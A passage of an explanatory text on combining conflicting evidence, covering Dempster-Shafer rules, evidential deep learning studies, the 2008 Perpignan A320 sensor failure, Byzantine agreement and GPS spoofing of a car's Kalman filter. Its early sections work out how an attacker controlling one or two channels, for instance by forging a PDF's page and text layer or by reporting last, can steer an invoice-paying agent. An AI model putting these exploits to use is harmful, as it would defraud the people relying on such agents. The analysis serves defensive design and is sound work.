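In the earlier veto example, two honest channels each put 0.9 on account A and 0.1 on account B, and an attacker's channel put everything on B. The next table shows each rule's result when the reports arrive one at a time, with the attacker's report first or last.

| Rule | Attacker reports first | Attacker reports last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dempster | B 1 | B 1 |
| Discounting the attacker to 0.8 | A 0.94, B 0.06 | The same |
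| Discounting all three channels to 0.8 | A 0.67, B 0.29, don't know 0.03 | The same |
| Yager | A 0.81, B 0.10, don't know 0.09 | B 0.19, don't know 0.81 |
| Dubois and Prade | A 0.81, B 0.10, "A or B" 0.09 | B 0.19, "A or B" 0.81 |
| Smets | Empty set 0.99, B 0.01 | The same |
| PCR5 | A 0.73, B 0.27 | A 0.48, B 0.52 |
| Murphy | A 0.77, B 0.23 | The same |

Denœux notes that most of the replacement rules are not associative, so the result can depend on how the sources are grouped. This is a nuisance when the sources are honest, but an attacker can exploit it. Under Yager's rule, the same three reports give A a belief of 0.81 if the attacker reports first and zero if the attacker reports last. Under PCR5, the last source to report can keep belief in A at or below one half, no matter how many honest channels have already backed it. An attacker who controls when a page finishes loading may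 be able to report last.

A designer can avoid the problem by collecting all the reports before combining them. But under Yager's rule, "don't know" then gets 0.99, B gets 0.01, and A still gets nothing. Adding honest channels makes this worse. With ten of them, "don't know" gets all but one part in ten billion. One liar can therefore turn the answer into "don't know" at any time. That is much better than paying the thief, but it still lets a competitor stop an invoice from being paid.

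Discounting works best when the agent knows which channel to doubt. At a reliability of 0.8, the attacker's report leaves 0.2 on "don't know", so it can favor B over A by at most 1 to 0.2, or 5 to 1. The honest channels favor A by 81 to 1, so the combined odds for A are at least 81 to 5, or about 94 percent. This is the same limit as in the supplier example, where the 20 percent discount corresponds to a 20 percent chance that the channel is compromised.

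That protection depends on the agent estimating the channel's reliability roughly correctly. If the agent gives the attacker's channel a reliability of 0.99, the limit rises to 100 to 1, which exceeds the honest channels' 81 to 1, and A falls to 45 percent. If the agent doesn't know which channel to doubt and discounts all three to 0.8, A drops to 67 percent.

Murphy's average doesn't need such a number, and an attacker who controls one of three channels contributes only a third of the average. But if the attacker controls two of the three, the average favors B by 0.7 to 0.3, and combining the average with itself raises support for B to 93 percent.

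### Sources that lie

Discounting treats an unreliable source like a stopped clock, whose reading has no connection with the time. A liar's statement does have a connection with the truth. In 2012 Frédéric Pichon, Didier Dubois and Thierry Denœux separated these two defects in a paper on relevance and truthfulness. An *irrelevant* source knows nothing about the question, so the agent should ignore its report. A relevant but *untruthful* source knows the answer and reports the opposite, so the agent should believe the negation of the report. If a relevant source tells the truth with probability p, the corrected mass function is:

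m′(A) = p × m(A) + (1 − p) × m(not A)

The veto example has only two accounts, so a report of B from a channel that is certain to be lying is evidence for A. If the agent thinks the third channel lies with probability 0.2, the corrected report puts 0.8 on B and 0.2 on A, and the combined belief in A is 95 percent. Discounting gives 94 percent because it doesn't count a lie about B in favor of A.

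The gain mostly disappears in realistic cases. If the supplier's account could be any of thousands, reversing a report of "9052" rules out only one of them. A clever attacker also won't lie every time. One who knows that the agent reverses a channel's reports can mislead it by sending the truth through that channel.

More usefully, this work traces each combination rule to an assumption about which sources are truthful. Dempster's rule assumes that every source is truthful, so the answer lies in the overlap of their reports. If one source reports X, another reports Y, and the agent knows only that at least one is truthful, the answer lies in "X or Y". Denœux's 2007 paper credits Smets with the same interpretation, stated in terms of reliability. On this view, Zadeh's example of the two doctors requires no new formula, because the result follows from what the analyst already believes about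 them.

Suppose instead that the agent knows at most one of the three channels in the veto example is compromised, but not which one. It should then accept only an account that at least two channels support. Both uncompromised channels support A with weight 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and in every other combination at least two channels support B, so the result is A with 0.81 and B with 0.19. This limits the attacker's influence without requiring the agent to single out a channel or estimate its reliability. But if the attacker controls two channels, the same rule returns B with certainty, so the assumed limit on compromised channels has to be based on knowledge of who can write to which channel.

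### Reliability from agreement

One popular substitute for that knowledge is to infer reliability from the reports themselves, by trusting a source less the more it disagrees with the others. Much of the recent work does this inside neural networks. Under *evidential deep learning*, a method from 2018, a network that classifies an input produces an amount of evidence for each possible answer, and a simple formula turns these amounts into masses. With n possible answers, evidence eᵢ for answer i, and total evidence E:

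m(answer i) = eᵢ / (E + n)

m(don't know) = n / (E + n)

With three diseases and 97 units of evidence for meningitis, the mass on meningitis is 0.97 and the mass on "don't know" is 0.03. With no evidence, all the mass is on "don't know".

*Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues, 2025) adds an automatic discount. The system computes a degree of conflict for each pair of channels, which is high only if the channels favor different answers and both leave little mass on "don't know". A channel's reliability is the product of (1 − conflict) over all the other channels. The system discounts each channel according to its reliability and then averages the results.

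The conflict between Zadeh's doctors is 0.99, so the system gives each a reliability of 0.01. It then puts 0.99 on "don't know" and 0.005 each on meningitis and concussion. A setting that discounts the doctors less puts 0.69 on "don't know" and 0.153 on each diagnosis. A plain average splits the belief between the two diagnoses and puts nothing on "don't know", so the result looks as certain as if the doctors had agreed.

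Bezirganyan and colleagues tested the method on five datasets that describe each object through several views, such as different sets of image features. They created conflicts by replacing one of an object's views with one from an object of another class, then measured how often a conflicting example got a higher uncertainty than an ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5. On the Caltech object pictures, their method scored 1.00, against 0.72 for Dempster's rule and 0.54 for an average. On handwritten digits, it scored 0.80, against 0.61 for Dempster's rule. On a set of scene photographs, it scored 0.53, no better than the others, because the separate views were already so uncertain that swapping one caused little measurable conflict. Classification accuracy didn't change on any of the datasets.

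With only two channels, the method cannot favor one over the other, and Bezirganyan and colleagues deliberately discount both. For the invoice with two account numbers, the method would assign all the weight to "don't know", which is a reasonable signal to hold the payment.

With three channels, the majority determines which answer is favored. Applying the discounting formulas to the veto example puts 0.93 on "don't know", and the remainder favors A by about 6 to 1. An attacker can control two of the three channels by forging both the page and the text layer of a PDF. "Don't know" is then again 0.93, but the remainder favors B by about 25 to 1, because the system discounts the honest channel most heavily for disagreeing with both of the others.

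### Reliability from experience

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting*, weight sources by their record in past cases where the right answer later became known. They group cases with similar features and, within each group, examine those where the combined decision was wrong. In these cases, the source closest to the truth gains credit, and any source that failed to favor the truth loses credit according to how much the result changes without it. These scores set the sources' weights in later cases of the same kind. The final rule mixes a weighted average with a version of Dubois and Prade's rule, using more of the latter as conflict rises.

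Li and colleagues used decision trees as their sources. These are simple classifiers that apply a series of tests to the data. On 16 public datasets, the method's average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 85.78 out of 100. It had the best average rank against eight other evidence-theory methods and three strong conventional classifiers. Removing the historical weights reduced performance more than removing any other part. The method also continued to perform well when they added noise to the features or to the training labels.

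The scores help a patient attacker. The compromised channel contributes to no errors before the attack, so it builds up a good score and has the most influence on the invoice the attacker targets. Track records also require someone to find out afterwards which channel was right, and for a diverted payment that may take weeks.

In *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits*, Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026) let each modality's reliability depend on the current input. Their example is a camera that is trustworthy in daylight and nearly useless in a dark tunnel. In their system, C2MF, a separate network makes a prediction from each modality. Another network takes all the inputs together and sets the weights of a *probabilistic circuit*, a network of sums and products that can compute exact probabilities. The circuit combines the predictions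 into one answer. It also gives each modality a credibility score, equal to how much the final probabilities would change if the system left that modality out.

Their main test uses spoken and handwritten digits. For the digits 1, 5 and 8, they replaced 70 percent of the training images with images of other digits, and for 0, 6 and 7 they did the same to the recordings. They then replaced the affected modality in every test example of those six digits. A circuit with fixed weights got 70.1 percent of the test examples right, and C2MF got 99.6 percent. They also tested a version that uses the credibility scores as weights. Fixed scores usually favored the recording, so they identified the clean modality in 83 percent of cases when the image was wrong but in only about 17 percent when the recording was wrong. The context-dependent scores were right almost every time. On indoor scenes with color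 and depth images, the gain was smaller, from 53.7 to 61.0 percent.

The digits result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar faults than it looks. The experiment corrupted the same digits in the same modality during training and testing, so the system could learn to discount the image whenever the recording was of a five. Tenali and colleagues acknowledge that their corruptions are synthetic and tied to particular classes, and that real failures may be less regular. The credibility score is also weak against attacks because it measures an input's influence on the answer. A forged input that changes the answer scores highly unless the system has already been trained to discount similar inputs.

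A second experiment suggests that the benefit depends on having a pattern to learn. In *Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts*, Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to three "experts" in medicine, physics and computer science answering multiple-choice questions. All three were the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with different instructions. Context-dependent weights and fixed weights learned from the same data both got 66.54 percent of answers right. Picking an expert at random got 62.62 percent, and always picking the expert in the question's subject got 67.16 percent. Ideal selection was less than five points better than random selection, so learning which expert to trust could add little.

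### When a plain average does as well

These systems are more complicated than averaging, so it matters whether they perform better. Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) compared combination rules for drone detection in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection*. In one test, they used video, sound and radio signals to decide whether a drone was present, with noise added to the video and sound. They trained an evidential network for each sensor and changed only the rule that combined the outputs.

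| Method | Accuracy with noisy video and sound |
| --- | --- |
| Conventional networks with learned fixed weights | 92.42% |
| Evidential networks, plain average | 97.20% |
| Evidential networks, Dempster's rule | 97.53% |

The evidential networks helped, but the choice between Dempster's rule and the average made no detectable difference. The 1,320 test segments came from only 33 independent recordings, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.68 points in favor of the average to 1.67 in favor of Dempster's rule. When Golovchits and colleagues degraded the radio signal as well, both methods fell to about 65 percent accuracy, close to the 63.6 percent from always answering "drone". Dempster's rule was better calibrated in the main test, where its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by a mean of 9 points, compared with 25 for the plain average.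 But a standard correction applied to the conventional networks reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy to about 6 points.

Golovchits and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of useful conflict. When sensors observe the same scene and mostly agree, a rule for resolving disagreements has little effect. They had set the system to fall back on the most certain sensor if the conflict went above 0.9. It never did in the main test, and when every sensor was degraded it did so only a few times, when the fallback no longer helped. In another test, which tracked drones with color and infrared cameras, "drone" was the only class, so two sensors could never support rival answers and the conflict was always zero. Golovchits and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Suttorp and colleagues that conflict-based discounting performed the same as averaging on a drone benchmark with almost no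 conflict, and they recommend averaging as the default for sensors that largely duplicate each other.

Emotion recognition should offer more conflict, because a person can smile while sounding angry. Usama and Jung (2026), in *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition*, trained evidential networks and a Dempster-Shafer fusion layer together, using the degree of conflict as a training signal. Their system recognized 84.3 percent of emotions in a dataset of acted conversations, against 81.7 percent for the best competing system, and 82.4 percent against 78.1 percent in recordings of brain activity and other body signals. With heavy noise added to the sound, their system was still 71.2 percent accurate, while systems that rely on attention, a learned weighting of the inputs, fell to 45.3 percent. Sending the 20 percent of cases with the highest conflict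 to a human reviewer caught 80 percent of the errors.

Those headline comparisons don't contradict the drone result, because they compare whole systems that differ in more than the combination rule. The review figure is more relevant to an agent, which can also stop and ask. But that figure comes from people whose face and voice happened to conflict, and an attacker who can alter both channels can keep the conflict low.

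### Can a network know what it doesn't know?

In all the evidential systems, the mass that each network puts on "don't know" determines how much its report counts. Several theorists doubt that this number measures how much the network doesn't know. A network's uncertainty about a kind of input should shrink as it sees more examples of it. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that for a wide class of these methods it doesn't, even with unlimited data.

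Their proof shows that training pushes the network's output towards a fixed target that doesn't depend on the number of training examples. In the most common version, the total evidence E at that target is a constant the engineer chose before training. With three diseases and a constant of 100, an ideally trained network puts 3/103, or about 0.03, on "don't know". With a constant of 10, it puts 3/13, or about 0.23. If one hospital trained its network with a constant of 100 and another used 10, Dempster's rule would give more weight to the first hospital's network for that reason alone.

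Shen and colleagues argue that the methods work in practice because they detect inputs unlike the training data. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) adds that the resulting uncertainty may correctly rank one input as less certain than another without giving a meaningful amount for either. A ranking is enough for choosing which cases to send to a person, but discounting and Dempster's rule need meaningful amounts because their formulas multiply them.

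Defenders of evidential learning have mostly accepted the theoretical critique but still use the method. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses evidential learning to estimate how relevant search results are, accepts the critique and treats the method as a useful heuristic, not an exact measure. It notes that stopping training early and penalizing overconfident outputs can keep the estimates informative. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) instead derives the training objective from a standard method of approximate Bayesian inference, and reports better results than earlier evidential methods. A Bayesian derivation alone can't answer the critique, because Shen and colleagues found the same fixed target behind an earlier training objective with a similar derivation.

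The drone study tested how well the "don't know" mass separated the system's errors from its correct answers. With Dempster's rule, the mass scored 0.935, where 0.5 is guessing. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out the predicted probabilities are, scored 0.942, so the "don't know" mass offered no advantage over it.

Shen and colleagues propose training several networks on different random samples of the data, measuring how much their predictions differ, and teaching a single network to reproduce that variation. This takes more computing time, but the resulting uncertainty does reflect how well the data determines the answer. It still wouldn't reveal a forgery, because a well-made false invoice resembles the training data as closely as a genuine one does, so the networks' predictions would agree for both.

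## An airliner whose faulty sensors agreed

On November 27, 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, in southern France, killing all seven people on board. Water from a careless wash had frozen and jammed two of its three angle-of-attack sensors at almost the same reading, and the flight computers relied on the two that matched. Engineers have several methods for settling disagreements between sensors, some with mathematical guarantees. Those guarantees all assume a limit on how many sensors are wrong, and two faulty sensors out of three exceeded it.

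### Two frozen sensors

XL Airways Germany had leased the aircraft from Air New Zealand and was about to return it. Flight 888T was meant to check the aircraft's systems before the handover, according to *Information Sheet I*, a summary from the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau. Two XL Airways pilots flew it, with an Air New Zealand pilot in the observer's seat.

An aircraft's *angle of attack* is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. In level flight, a slower aircraft needs a larger angle to produce enough lift. Beyond a certain angle, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The A320 measures the angle with three small vanes on the fuselage. Normally its computers use the readings to keep the aircraft below the stalling angle, even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. Airbus calls automatic limits like this one *protections*.

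*Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) reproduces the BEA report's history of the flight and its findings. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors. Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and stayed there. The A320 heats the vanes but not the sensor bodies behind them, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the report. At about 32,000 feet the water froze on the internal bearings. Both vanes jammed within the same two minutes, one at 4.2 degrees and the other at 3.8.

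The readings matched because both vanes were correctly showing the angle for level cruising flight when the ice locked them in place.

Nearly 40 minutes later, the crew began a check of the protections at about 3,000 feet, although Airbus's manual for such checks specifies 14,000 feet. The check involves slowing the aircraft until the protections respond. They should have stopped the deceleration at 107 knots, but they did not respond because two of the sensors still showed about 4 degrees. At 99 knots, with the nose 18.6 degrees above the horizon, sensor 3 set off the stall warning.

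The captain applied full thrust and pushed the stick forward. But the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to its nose-up limit as the aircraft slowed, and full thrust pitched the nose up further. The computers then switched to a simpler control mode without automatic trim. The message "USE MAN PITCH TRIM" appeared, an instruction to adjust the stabilizer by hand, but nobody did. The recording ends 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

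### What the computers and the crew had to go on

According to the BEA findings that Albright reproduces, the monitoring system gave no warning because the two sensors had jammed almost simultaneously and at the same angle. Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and Redundancy* (2019) describes the flaw as majority rule, which let two failed sensors outvote the good one.

Sensor 3 still set off the stall warning. In a pilots' forum, BOAC and NigelOnDraft (2010) disagreed about whether the computers had outvoted it. Its reading triggered the warning but not the protections, so both were partly right. In *Airbus crash/training flight* (CONF iture, mm43 and infrequentflyer789, 2010), mm43 inferred that any one sensor can set off the warning, and another forum member argued that an automatic protection should need stronger evidence than a warning does. That is sensible, because a false warning is a nuisance,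 while a false command to push the nose down can cause a crash. An agent could likewise let any one channel put a payment on hold but require confirmation from more than one before paying.

The pilots' displays made matters worse. They show the speeds at which the protections should act, and the computers work these out from the current speed and angle. In level flight, lift equals weight, and lift is proportional to the square of the speed times a coefficient that grows with the angle. So:

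limit speed = current speed × √(lift coefficient at current angle / lift coefficient at limiting angle)

The angle from a working vane rises as the speed falls, so the limit speed stays the same, but a jammed vane holds the square root constant. If it were 0.6, the display would show a limit of 120 knots at a speed of 200, and a limit of 72 knots at a speed of 120, so the aircraft could never slow down enough to reach the displayed limit. The BEA found this pattern in the displayed limits, which were too low and proportional to airspeed.

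Two other sources of information could have exposed the fault. The aircraft calculates its weight in two ways, from the takeoff weight minus the fuel burned and from the angle of attack. The measured angle was too small for the speed, which made the aircraft seem lighter than it was. The two results therefore differed, and the computers generated a "CHECK GW" (gross weight) message, which the crew didn't notice. The written programme for the flight also gave minimum speeds, which the crew didn't take into account. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* quotes the BEA as attributing the loss of control to the improvised check as well as the jammed sensors.

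Boeing's 737 MAX had the opposite weakness. It has two independent angle-of-attack sensors (Fear of Landing, *The faulty AOA sensor on Ethiopian flight 302*, 2023), but its MCAS software, which could push the nose down, relied on only one of them at a time. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the left sensor failed within a minute of takeoff and gave readings far too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and all 157 people on board died. Comparing the two sensors would have revealed a problem, though not which sensor was wrong. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off when they disagree.

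### What a vote can guarantee

Suppose the true angle at the vanes is 14 degrees and a working vane is accurate to within 1 degree. The table shows the result each of three methods gives when none, one or two of the vanes have jammed near 4 degrees.

| Readings | Average | Median | Marzullo's interval, allowing for one faulty sensor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13.8, 14.1, 14.2 | 14.0 | 14.1 | 13.1 to 15.1 |
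| 4.2, 13.8, 14.1 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 13.1 to 14.8 |
| 3.8, 4.2, 14.1 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 3.2 to 4.8 |

A single bad reading can move the average by any amount, but the median, or middle reading, is much harder to distort. If there are 2f + 1 sensors and at most f are faulty, the median lies within the range of the correct readings, however wrong the faulty ones are, because moving it outside that range would take at least f + 1 faulty readings on the same side. With three sensors, f is 1, so the guarantee covers the second row but not the third.

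*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) deals with sensors that report a range instead of a single number. A correct sensor's range contains the true value, so if at most f of n sensors are faulty, the true value lies in at least n − f of the ranges. The method finds all the points that lie in at least n − f ranges and returns the shortest interval that covers them. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used proof-checking software to show that this interval always contains the true value if at most f sensors are faulty.

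In the last row the interval is 3.2 to 4.8, far from the true value of 14, because two sensors are faulty and the calculation allows for only one. It is also the narrowest interval in the table, so the wrong answer looks the most precise. Allowing for two faulty sensors would give 2.8 to 15.1. That is too wide to control an aircraft with, but it contains the true value and makes it obvious that the readings don't determine what that value is.

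Marzullo's interval can also change sharply when a reading changes slightly. With one faulty sensor allowed, the ranges 0 to 4, 4 to 8 and 6 to 10 give an interval of 4 to 8. If the first range ends at 3.99 instead, the interval becomes 6 to 8. Rushby generally prefers a later method by Schmid and Schossmaier, in which small changes in the readings cause only small changes in the result. With one fault allowed, its interval runs from the second-highest lower end to the second-lowest upper end, which is 4 to 8 in both cases. This method does no better with two jammed vanes, for which it gives 3.2 to 5.2.

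*Fault Tolerant Integration of Abstract Sensor*, a 1993 paper, defines a sensor as faulty if its range does not contain the true value. By that definition, the jammed vanes became faulty only when the aircraft slowed down, so both would have passed an accuracy test during cruise.

### Readings over time

A computer that knows how a system moves can also compare readings over time. In 2014 Hamza Fawzi, Paulo Tabuada and Suhas Diggavi studied how well this protects against an attacker. They assumed that the system follows known linear equations, and that the attacker can change the readings of only a fixed set of sensors, but by any amount. The defender doesn't know which sensors are in the set. They proved that no method can guarantee to recover the system's state if the attacker controls half or more of the sensors whose readings would differ between two possible states.

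Suppose a train travels at a constant 10 meters per second and has a speedometer and two position sensors, one of which an attacker controls. Over three seconds, one position sensor reads 100, 110 and 120 meters, while the other reads 150, 160 and 170. Both histories are physically possible, and the speedometer would read 10 in either case, so the data can't show which position is false. The attacker controls only one of the three sensors, but that is half of the relevant ones. A third position sensor would settle the question.

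The same reasoning shows why the A320's weight calculation was valuable. It checked the angle of attack against the takeoff weight and the fuel burned, neither of which depended on the vanes. In effect, the aircraft had other relevant sensors besides its three vanes, but the vote that controlled the protections didn't include them.

### When a faulty part tells different stories

Sometimes several computers have to reach the same decision even though a faulty part gives them conflicting information. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described this as a problem of Byzantine generals, some of whom are traitors. In their model, every message arrives and its recipient knows who sent it, but a traitor can send anything to anyone. They proved that the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of all the generals are traitors. RVS, a research group at Bielefeld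 University, links the work to efforts to verify the operating system of an early digital flight-control computer.

Three generals can't guarantee that the loyal ones will act together if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they received. The first lieutenant received "attack", but the second reports having received "retreat". Either the commander sent different orders or the second lieutenant is lying, and the first can't tell which. The first has to attack, in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who really had received "retreat" would have to retreat, so a treacherous commander can make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

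Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem, because each lieutenant then has three versions of the order and follows the majority. If a treacherous commander sends "attack" to two lieutenants and "retreat" to the third, all three get the same two-to-one majority for attacking. If one lieutenant is the traitor instead, the other two each have two true versions and at most one false one.

Such faults occur in real aircraft. In one A320 incident, a thrust reverser stayed deployed on one engine while the crew was aborting a landing. In *Byzantine Generals Attack an Airbus A320*, Daniels (2024) considers this a variant of the generals' problem. Digital signatures make the problem easier, because a traitor can't alter a signed message before passing it on. But a signature only proves who sent a message, so a jammed vane's reading of 4.2 degrees could be validly signed and still wrong.

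The Bielefeld computer scientist Peter Ladkin points out in *Airbus crash/training flight* (PBL, 2010) that the sensor failures at Perpignan were not Byzantine. A jammed vane gives the same wrong number to every computer that reads it. Five vanes would be enough for a median to survive two such failures, while a system that must also survive two Byzantine faults needs seven participants.

### One cause, several failures

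Adding vanes protects much better against separate failures that happen to coincide than against a *common-mode failure*, in which one cause makes several channels wrong together. Suppose each vane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of jamming on a given flight, independently of the others. The chance that at least two out of three jam is then about 3 in 100 million. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone has washed the aircraft badly enough to jam most of its vanes. The bad wash is then over 300 times as likely to defeat the vote as independent failures are. With five vanes, independent failures would defeat the vote only once in 100 billion flights, but a bad wash would still defeat it once in 100,000.

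In the forum discussion, infrequentflyer789 made the same point with algebra. To survive m false readings, a vote needs at least 2m + 1 sensors. If a careless wash jams two-thirds of the sensors, however many there are, then n sensors would have to satisfy:

n ≥ 2 × (2n / 3) + 1

No positive number does, since the right-hand side is always larger than n.

The bounds are correct for a given number of failures, but the designer has to know how many failures one event can cause. An agent that runs three text-extraction programs on one invoice faces the same problem, because whoever wrote the file can mislead all three at once. An attacker can similarly plant one claim in two channels. Weighting each source by its estimated noise, as a self-driving car's position system does, wouldn't have saved the A320 either, because a jammed vane's readings have almost no noise.

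That lack of noise is itself a clue. Another forum member, Machinbird, noted that the vanes had stopped moving, and suggested software that looks for unnatural stillness and compares different kinds of measurement. Others objected that a steady reading is normal in cruise, and that a rule against stillness would miss a vane that drifted or gave random values. Ladkin objected more broadly that anyone can invent a rule for the last accident, but the next one will probably involve something else, so designers need methods that cover whole classes of failure.

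### How aviation responded

The same kind of failure had the opposite effect on an Airbus A321 near Pamplona, Spain, on November 5, 2014. Two vanes had jammed during the climb, and Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* reports that they showed 4.5 degrees. The angle at which the protections act falls as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and at Mach 0.675, about two-thirds of that speed, it was down to 4.2 degrees. The protections therefore pushed the nose down, although the aircraft was not close to a stall. The third vane was working, but the computer rejected its reading because the other two were similar and it treated them as correct. *AD 2015-0087* (2015), a directive from Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, warned that in the worst case even pulling the stick all the way back can't stop such a dive.

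The crew regained control by switching off one of the units that supply the computers with air data, even though its information looked correct. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* explains that the computers had already rejected the unit connected to the good vane. With a second unit off, the computers switched to a mode without the protection that was pushing the nose down.

One response was to check the vanes against a different kind of measurement. Identical sensors are easier to compare and maintain, according to Elmenreich (2008), but they tend to fail together. If bright light disrupts one infrared distance sensor, it will disrupt every other sensor of that type. Sensors of different types avoid this, but the software that combines them has to allow for their different errors. The US Department of Transportation published a directive requiring new A320-family flight software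 that better detects jammed vanes, including several jammed at once. According to a pilot in *A320 AOA* (Rocket3837 and Fursty Ferret, 2023), the software checks each vane against the load factor, the ratio of lift to weight. For example, an aircraft flying level at 100 knots can't be at an angle of 4 degrees if that angle would produce far too little lift at that speed.

This check can reject two vanes that agree, which a majority vote can't do, but designers need an accurate model of how the aircraft flies and have to decide how large a mismatch to tolerate. Rejecting two vanes also puts the aircraft into a mode with fewer protections. EASA separately ordered operators to replace angle-of-attack sensors, in a directive first issued in 2015 and last revised as *AD 2015-0135R3* (2018). Better sensors are less likely to jam, but three sensors of the same design can still share a weakness.

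Pilots also wanted a warning when the vanes disagree. CONF iture argued that this would add no complexity, since the computers had already detected the disagreement to reject a sensor, and that no crew would have continued a test of the protections after seeing it. That seems right for this flight, although infrequentflyer789 doubted that the warning would have stopped a crew already carrying out the check far below the specified altitude. The A320's manuals now include such a warning. But every extra message takes some of the crew's attention, and the crew of flight 888T had already missed one, "CHECK GW". That message also directed them to the aircraft's weight when the fault was in the vanes. An agent that told its user only that "the document could not be verified" would have much the same problem.

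The last resort is to hand control to the crew. Pilots can use evidence that the software doesn't, but Ladkin, citing research on how people operate complex systems, warned that they usually can't rescue a system when they are suddenly given its conflicting data. After Perpignan, the BEA recommended that EASA study how crews learn that the control mode has changed, and improve their training for recovery from near-stalls. Such mode changes still cause serious incidents. On July 6, 2026, a British Airways A320 lost its usual stall protection after an air-data failure and had two stall warnings before landing safely, according to MiGFlug's *A Sensor Failure Stripped an A320’s Stall Protection* (2026). How well a handover works depends heavily on when it happens. The crew near Pamplona had time to message technicians on the ground before deciding what to switch off. On flight 888T, the computers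 handed over the trim ten seconds after the first stall warning, with the stabilizer already at its limit and the sea about 2,600 feet below.

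## A self-driving car's position estimate under GPS spoofing

The A320's computers compared three identical vanes and rejected the one that disagreed. A self-driving car usually combines readings from different kinds of sensors in an average that gives more weight to the more precise readings. In 2020 a research team showed that false satellite signals could dominate this average even while a laser scanner was tracking the car's position. This happened mainly when the scanner's readings and the car's own running estimate were briefly uncertain. A false signal can get a high weight because the weights reflect how widely a sensor's readings scatter, and an attacker can make the signal scatter very little.

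### How the car works out where it is

To stay in its lane, a self-driving car has to know its position to within centimeters. It typically uses three sources. A GPS receiver gives a position anywhere on Earth, but buildings reflect the signals and cause errors. A laser scanner, or LiDAR, measures the distances to surrounding surfaces, and software matches the scan to a stored map. Rain, fog or an outdated map can spoil the match. Motion sensors measure acceleration and rotation, which lets the car update its last known position, but small errors build up over time.

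*GPS spoofing* means broadcasting fake satellite signals stronger than the real ones, so that the receiver computes a position the attacker has chosen. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won et al., 2020) cites an investigation that found 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian ships in Russia from 2016 onwards. Many engineers expected sensor fusion to protect cars, because it combines GPS with other inputs.

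### Why precise readings get more weight

Suppose two sensors measure how far the car is from the center of its lane, and report x₁ and x₂. Their errors are independent and average out to zero. The *variance* of a sensor, σ², is its average squared error, and the square root of the variance, the standard deviation, is the typical size of an error. If the first reading gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, then:

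estimate = w × x₁ + (1 − w) × x₂

variance of the estimate = w² × σ₁² + (1 − w)² × σ₂²

The best w makes this variance as small as possible, which happens where its slope is zero:

2w × σ₁² − 2(1 − w) × σ₂² = 0

w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Each reading's weight is therefore proportional to 1 divided by its variance, so statisticians call the method *inverse-variance weighting*. The combined estimate has variance 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²), which is smaller than either sensor's variance.

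Suppose GPS puts the car 30 centimeters right of center, with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters, and the laser scanner puts it at the center, with a standard deviation of 5 centimeters. The car weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, which is 100 for GPS and 400 for the scanner when distances are in meters. GPS gets 20 percent of the weight, so the estimate is 6 centimeters right of center. If fog raises the scanner's standard deviation to 20 centimeters, its inverse variance drops to 25. GPS then gets 80 percent of the weight, and the estimate moves to 24 centimeters right of center, although neither reading has changed.

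The formula for the combined variance doesn't include the gap between the two readings. In clear weather, the combined standard deviation is about 4.5 centimeters whether the sensors agree perfectly or differ by 3 meters. Like Dempster's rule, the formula can produce a confident estimate from readings that strongly disagree, so the system needs a separate test to detect the conflict.

### The Kalman filter and its outlier test

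The *Kalman filter* repeats this weighting many times a second, treating its own prediction as one of the two readings. For a single position, it works in two steps:

Predict: x⁻ = x + movement since the last step, and P⁻ = P + Q

Update: G = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R), then x = x⁻ + G × (z − x⁻), and P = (1 − G) × P⁻

Here x is the current estimate and P is its variance. The motion sensors supply the movement, and Q is the uncertainty it adds. A new reading z, from GPS or the laser scanner, has its own variance R. The *Kalman gain* G is the weight on the new reading, the same inverse-variance weight as before. A full filter also tracks speed and orientation, using matrices instead of single numbers.

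Before the update, an outlier test compares the new reading with the prediction. A common version rejects the reading if:

(z − x⁻)² / (P⁻ + R) > 3.841

If the errors follow a normal distribution with the stated variances, an unspoofed reading fails this test 5 percent of the time. The test limits how far one false reading can move the estimate, because the reading must be close to the prediction to pass. But both the limit and the gain grow when the prediction is uncertain. The next table shows this for a GPS reading with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters.

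| Standard deviation of the prediction | Weight on GPS | Largest gap the test accepts | Largest shift from one GPS reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
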